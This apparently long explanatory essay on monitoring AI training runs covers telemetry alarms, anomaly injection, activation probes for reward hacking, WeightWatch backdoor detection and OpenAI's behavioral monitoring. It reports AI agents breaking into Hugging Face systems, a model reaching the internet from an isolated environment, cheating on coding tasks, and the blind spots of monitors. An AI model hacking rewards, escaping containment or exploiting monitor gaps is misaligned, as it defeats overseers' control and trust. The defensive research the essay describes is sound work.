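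Zhao and colleagues identified failures from the logged metrics, so the test excludes any problem that those metrics did not show. A threshold on KL divergence caught 51% of the failures, but the researchers left it out of the main comparison because they had also used KL divergence to define 38 of the 100 failures. The loss-spike rule can detect spikes reliably and still have low recall, because many failures do not begin with a spike. Many spikes are also harmless.

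The logs were also coarse. In the wider benchmark, a typical reinforcement-learning run had 518 logged points. The collection software returned at most about 3,000 rows for a pretraining run, which is about one step in ten for one run of 29,329 steps. Denser logs might reveal earlier warnings, especially if they included the internal signals that some fault-specific monitors use.

Early prediction can look much easier in a different set of runs. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 small image classifiers and used each run's settings and first five epochs to predict, very accurately, whether it would finish in the better half of its group. But the settings varied widely and may have determined much of the outcome before training began. The researchers also chose many settings near the boundary between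 success and failure, so they warn that their error rates do not apply to ordinary collections of runs.

### Testing a monitor with injected anomalies

Because real anomalies are scarce, engineers can add artificial ones to real logs:

1. Choose stretches from runs with no known problems, covering different stages of training.
2. Add a spike, level shift or drift of known size at a random step, using the rawest copy of the log.
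3. Run the whole pipeline, including any thinning, smoothing, alignment and normalization.
4. Count the anomaly as caught if an alarm follows within a set number of steps.
5. Report recall separately for each height and duration.
6. Run the unaltered logs through the same pipeline to count false alarms.

Testing only the final threshold would miss anomalies that earlier operations erase. For example, suppose the pipeline keeps every tenth step and raises an alarm when z exceeds 5. With independent, normal noise, the expected recall for rises of different heights and durations is:

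| Height of the rise | 1 step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the noise | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2% | 21% |
| 5 times the noise | 5% | 20% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 15 times the noise | 10% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

An engineer who injected only tall rises lasting 100 steps would report perfect recall for a monitor that misses 90% of tall spikes lasting one step. Each combination of height and duration also needs enough trials. If the true recall is 90%, 100 injections measure it to within about 6 percentage points, and 1,000 measure it to within about 2.

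Adding 0.18 to a logged loss reproduces only part of a real spike, which may also change the gradient norm, the weights and later losses. Injecting a fault into training itself, as Altenbernd and Wiesner did with bit flips, is more realistic but takes more computation. Engineers can also replay logs of real incidents, such as the erased branches of the K2-Horizon runs.

Even a realistic injection tests only the kind of anomaly its designer had in mind. Kakati added noise to the saved features of 21 encoders that had not declined. Noise that obscured the images' energy set off one alarm promptly in 12 to 14 of the encoders, but noise that obscured the images' shape never did. Testing only the first kind of noise would have suggested that the alarm worked fairly well.

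Emmott and colleagues therefore recommend testing with anomalies from a real process that differs from the one behind the normal data. Even these tests can't show how well a monitor detects unknown kinds of anomaly. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of injected anomalies, and the injected kinds make up 60% of the anomalies that really occur. Its overall recall could be anywhere from 57%, if it misses all the other kinds, to 97%, if it catches them all. The 60% is also a guess, because nobody can count the kinds of anomaly that no one has recognized.

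## What a telemetry alarm says about a model's behavior

Even a well-calibrated alarm shows only that a logged number departed from its baseline. Anyone who concludes from it that training has made the model dangerous relies on four premises:

1. The harmful change altered the model's weights.
2. The altered weights changed a quantity in the log.
3. That change stands out from ordinary training.
4. Someone reading the log can identify its cause.

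Suppose a harmful change always alters the weights, and each remaining premise holds half the time when those before it do. The monitor would then raise an alarm for a quarter of harmful changes, and the reader would correctly explain half of those, or an eighth of the total. If one run in 100 contains a harmful change, a run with no alarm would still have about a 0.75% chance of containing one.

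### Harm and the weights

Training affects a model only through its weights, so a harmful habit learned in training must alter them. But a model can also do harm while its weights stay fixed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says the incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations. An evaluation normally involves no training, so there would have been no loss or gradient to log.

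A model may also start a training run with a bad habit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured how often models cheated on coding tasks before reinforcement learning began. Models with a higher initial rate did not always reach widespread cheating sooner. A monitor that detects only changes would miss a habit that stayed constant from the start.

When the weights do change, the change can be small. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In some experiments, they froze the original weights and trained a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. This was enough to produce misaligned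 answers, so the number of trained values is a poor guide to the harm.

### What reward and KL divergence leave out

The reward log can look the same whether a model masters a task or cheats. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) explains that scoring compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. It also argues that high reward usually reflects real quality early in training, but strong optimization later pushes the model toward unusual responses that the scoring handles badly. The same rise in reward is therefore more suspicious late in a run than early on.

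The KL divergence from the reference model is a poor signal of an exploit that works on only a few prompts. In the standard objective that Wang and colleagues give, the penalty is β times the divergence averaged over all prompts, so such an exploit barely affects it.

Suppose that on 1% of prompts, the reference model would take a certain shortcut 1% of the time, and the trained model takes it 99% of the time. If the two models are otherwise identical, the divergence on those prompts is

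0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats per response.

Averaged over all prompts, this is 0.045 nats per response, or 0.000045 per token if responses have 1,000 tokens. A harmless change of style that added 0.01 nats to every token would be more than 200 times as large. The penalty would also do little to discourage the shortcut. With β = 0.05, it would subtract about 0.23 from the reward on an affected prompt, while passing the test might add 1.

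If the shortcut depends on the choice of one token, it stands out only in a log of individual tokens, where that token contributes about 4.5 nats and the others about 0.01 each. In a log of whole responses, the change of style adds 10 nats to a 1,000-token response and obscures that token's contribution.

### Gradient norms when the data change

Experiments by Rao and colleagues show how a clear spike can have an innocent explanation. The researchers took 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. To measure misalignment, they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

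The gradient norm spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, when the data switched once from risky answers to safe ones and once from safe to risky. A spike alone did not show which way the training was pushing the model, because an observation that is equally likely under two explanations does not change their relative odds.

The switches also affected behavior differently. Misalignment fell sharply within five steps, or 40 examples, of the first switch. After the second, the arrival of risky data was visible in the gradient norm, but the model's answers changed little at first, and it seemed resistant to becoming misaligned again.

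This resistance turned out to depend on answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the second risky phase made the model misaligned again. The original result therefore made the realignment look more lasting than it was, even though it came from testing behavior directly.

Answer length may also help explain why gradient norms were lower on safe data, because longer answers reduce the noise in the gradient if training averages the loss over tokens. Rao and colleagues suggest instead that the model may have resisted misalignment and so needed larger updates on risky data. Comparing norms on answers of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

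Another gradient spike, near step 200, did not coincide with a switch of data. The researchers also tracked the adapter's direction of movement. At each step t, they computed the cosine similarity between its displacement from step t to step t − 5 and its displacement from step t to step t + 5. The result is −1 for movement in a straight line, 0 for a right-angled turn, and +1 for a complete reversal. This measure also jumped near step 200, with no matching change in the misalignment scores. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

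An event list would show that the spikes at steps 700 and 1,400 came from data switches, but someone would still have to read the data or test the model to find out whether a switch was harmful. A useful control would be to switch between two safe datasets with answers of equal length. If the spike were just as tall, its height would not indicate whether a switch was safe.

### Reading activations for reward hacking

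Activations are more directly related to behavior than the gradient norm is, because they are part of the computation that produces each response. Anthropic reported in 2024 that linear classifiers, called probes, could predict from activations when a deliberately backdoored model would act on a hidden harmful goal. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means they scored a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time.

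Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking.
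2. Record the activations in the last four layers at every token as both versions write responses.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder for each layer. This small network re-expresses the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time.
4. Compress the features and train a linear classifier to estimate the probability that they came from the reward-hacking version.
5. Average the probabilities over all tokens in a response and then over the four layers. Flag the response if the result is at least 0.5.

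They then tested the monitor on versions of the models that were trained on a mix of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. The table gives the F1 scores, calculated with GPT-4o's verdicts on the responses as the correct answers.

| Reward-hacking share of training examples | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
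| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor had never seen activations from the mixed versions, so these scores are good evidence that it learned something general. However, its training labels showed which version of the model wrote each response, not whether the response cheated, so the monitor could have partly learned other differences between the two sets of training examples, such as their style. GPT-4o's verdicts can also be wrong. Finally, an F1 score from a test with many cheating responses does not show how precise the alarms would be if cheating were rare.

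Wilhelm and colleagues monitored models that had finished fine-tuning. During training, each update could change what the activations mean, so a classifier fitted at the start might gradually lose accuracy. An engineer could check for this by running the classifier on each checkpoint's activations for the same set of labeled responses. If its accuracy on that set fell, a change in its scores might reflect this loss of accuracy rather than a change in the model's behavior.

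### Why token scores need a threshold before an average

Averaging over a whole response works when reward hacking affects most of its tokens. It can hide a brief signal completely. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the classifier gives 990 of them a score of 0.05 and the other ten a score of 0.95. The average is

(990 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.059,

far below the threshold of 0.5. With these scores, half of the tokens would have to be suspicious before the monitor flagged the response. Averaging over layers has a similar effect, since one layer at 0.95 and three at 0.05 average 0.275.

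A monitor for brief events should apply its threshold to individual tokens first, then count how many exceed it, because the signal appears at different points in a response depending on the model. In tests by Wilhelm and colleagues, reward-hacking scores were high early in Llama's reasoning and then declined, while Qwen's rose toward the end. Averaging over the whole response mixes the parts where the signal is strong with those where it is weak.

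If a monitor flags a response whenever any token's score exceeds a threshold, every token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, and tokens are independent, the monitor will flag about 10% of harmless 1,000-token responses. To set a better threshold, an engineer can record the highest token score in each of many harmless responses and choose the level that only 1% of these scores exceed. This accounts for the number of tokens and any correlation between them, provided future responses have similar lengths and content.

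Averaging over a short window is a reasonable compromise. If the ten suspicious tokens are adjacent, a ten-token average still reaches 0.95, while one token at 0.95 among nine at 0.05 averages only 0.14. The average over the whole response is still useful for signals spread across many tokens.

### Which direction the weights moved

A monitor can also compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. One simple method is to run both on the same prompt and measure how much their activations differ. But fine-tuning also changes how a model handles many harmless prompts. Suppose a harmful habit moves the activations by (4, 0) and a harmless change of style moves them by (0, 10). The harmless change is larger, but only the harmful one moves them along the first axis.

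*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) finds such directions from the weights, without examples of the harmful behavior. Its method, WeightWatch, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and computes the singular vectors of the difference, which are the directions along which fine-tuning changed a layer's output most. It takes the top 20 from each of two matrices per layer. For every token, it measures the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. If any similarity falls outside the range seen so far, it flags the input and expands the range to include the new value.

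If n harmless inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, this rule's false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million harmless inputs the limit is about 0.26%.

The researchers tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors, which made them comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false-alarm rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were common in the ordinary prompts used to set the normal range.

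WeightWatch was tested against a simpler alarm, based on the size of activation differences, on five models that had acquired backdoors during reinforcement learning. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of harmless prompts, the simpler alarm caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered prompts in the five models. WeightWatch caught 99% to 100% with fewer false alarms. The simpler alarm worked well on two models, but catching as many triggered prompts in the other three would have required a lower threshold, and so more false alarms.

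WeightWatch can also help identify what changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and looked at those with the most extreme similarity to each direction. For Qwen, 26 directions involved emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies and the others in 26% and 6%. For OLMo, no direction involved politics, although political text made up about 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled. Training data can fail to produce a noticeable change along the main directions, which is another reason not to infer a change in behavior from a change in data.

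An engineer could try the same comparison on the checkpoints before and after a telemetry alarm. The directions would help the engineer choose which prompts to test, although Zhong and Raghunathan compared finished models, not checkpoints a few hundred steps apart. The method reveals a behavior only if something in the conversations activates it, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears, however many conversations there are.

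### Logging behavior during training

Inferring a model's behavior from an alarm takes far fewer steps if the log records behavior directly. Deng and colleagues built coding tasks with two known loopholes and a detector for responses that used them to cheat. They recorded the share of cheating responses at every step of 325 reinforcement-learning runs. The runs produced about 19.3 million responses over more than 75,000 steps, or roughly 250 per step. If responses are independent and 1% normally cheat, the share at each step has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. A rise to 5% would be more than six standard deviations, so an alarm could go off long before cheating became common.

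The timing of such a rise is hard to predict from other runs. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheat. Onset varied considerably between repeats with the same settings, so an onset earlier than in one reference run is not necessarily anomalous. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the average error was 24%. Their simulator, fitted to runs of a smaller model, reduced the error to 11%. Their detector also covers only the loopholes they built into the tasks, while a real run may contain unknown ones.

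OpenAI uses broader detectors, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Activation classifiers first check every sampled token. Automated investigators then examine flagged cases, including the model's actions and any available reasoning, and alert staff to serious ones. OpenAI already monitored its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, but it extended the monitoring requirement to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as generating the monitored responses.

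OpenAI had changed this arrangement by October, when it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI now skips the activation classifiers for frontier reinforcement-learning runs because of the classifiers' sensitivity. A language model reviews the activity in these runs directly, and an investigating agent examines whatever it flags. For sensitive work, another stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation.

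Where OpenAI still uses the classifiers first, it also reviews a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. According to Diario TI, the company is still assessing whether the classifiers detect unknown kinds of misalignment. The sample has only a 5% chance of including any one missed case, but if the classifiers miss 20 independent cases of the same kind, the chance of including at least one is 64%. The sample can therefore reveal a kind of case that the classifiers repeatedly miss, though it will usually miss an isolated one.

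In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. NDTV Profit reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This shows that behavioral monitoring can catch a serious event during training, but one detected case isn't enough to estimate how many others a monitor misses.

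OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, so that the model does not learn to hide misconduct to protect its reward. A flagged response can therefore still appear as a success in the reward log, so anyone analyzing the run has to store the flags separately and match them to the responses and training steps.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, says the company tracks misalignment flags across training steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It warns that monitors may miss misbehavior and that changing tasks make comparisons harder. A sudden rise in flags could therefore come from a new set of tasks, just as a gradient spike can come from new data. But a flag, unlike a gradient spike, points to a particular response that someone can read.

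The number of flags per step is itself telemetry, so an alarm for bursts should use the raw counts rather than an average. Suppose a run normally has one flag every two steps, and a single step has six. If flags occur independently, about one step in 70,000 would have six or more by chance, but the burst would barely change a 100-step average.
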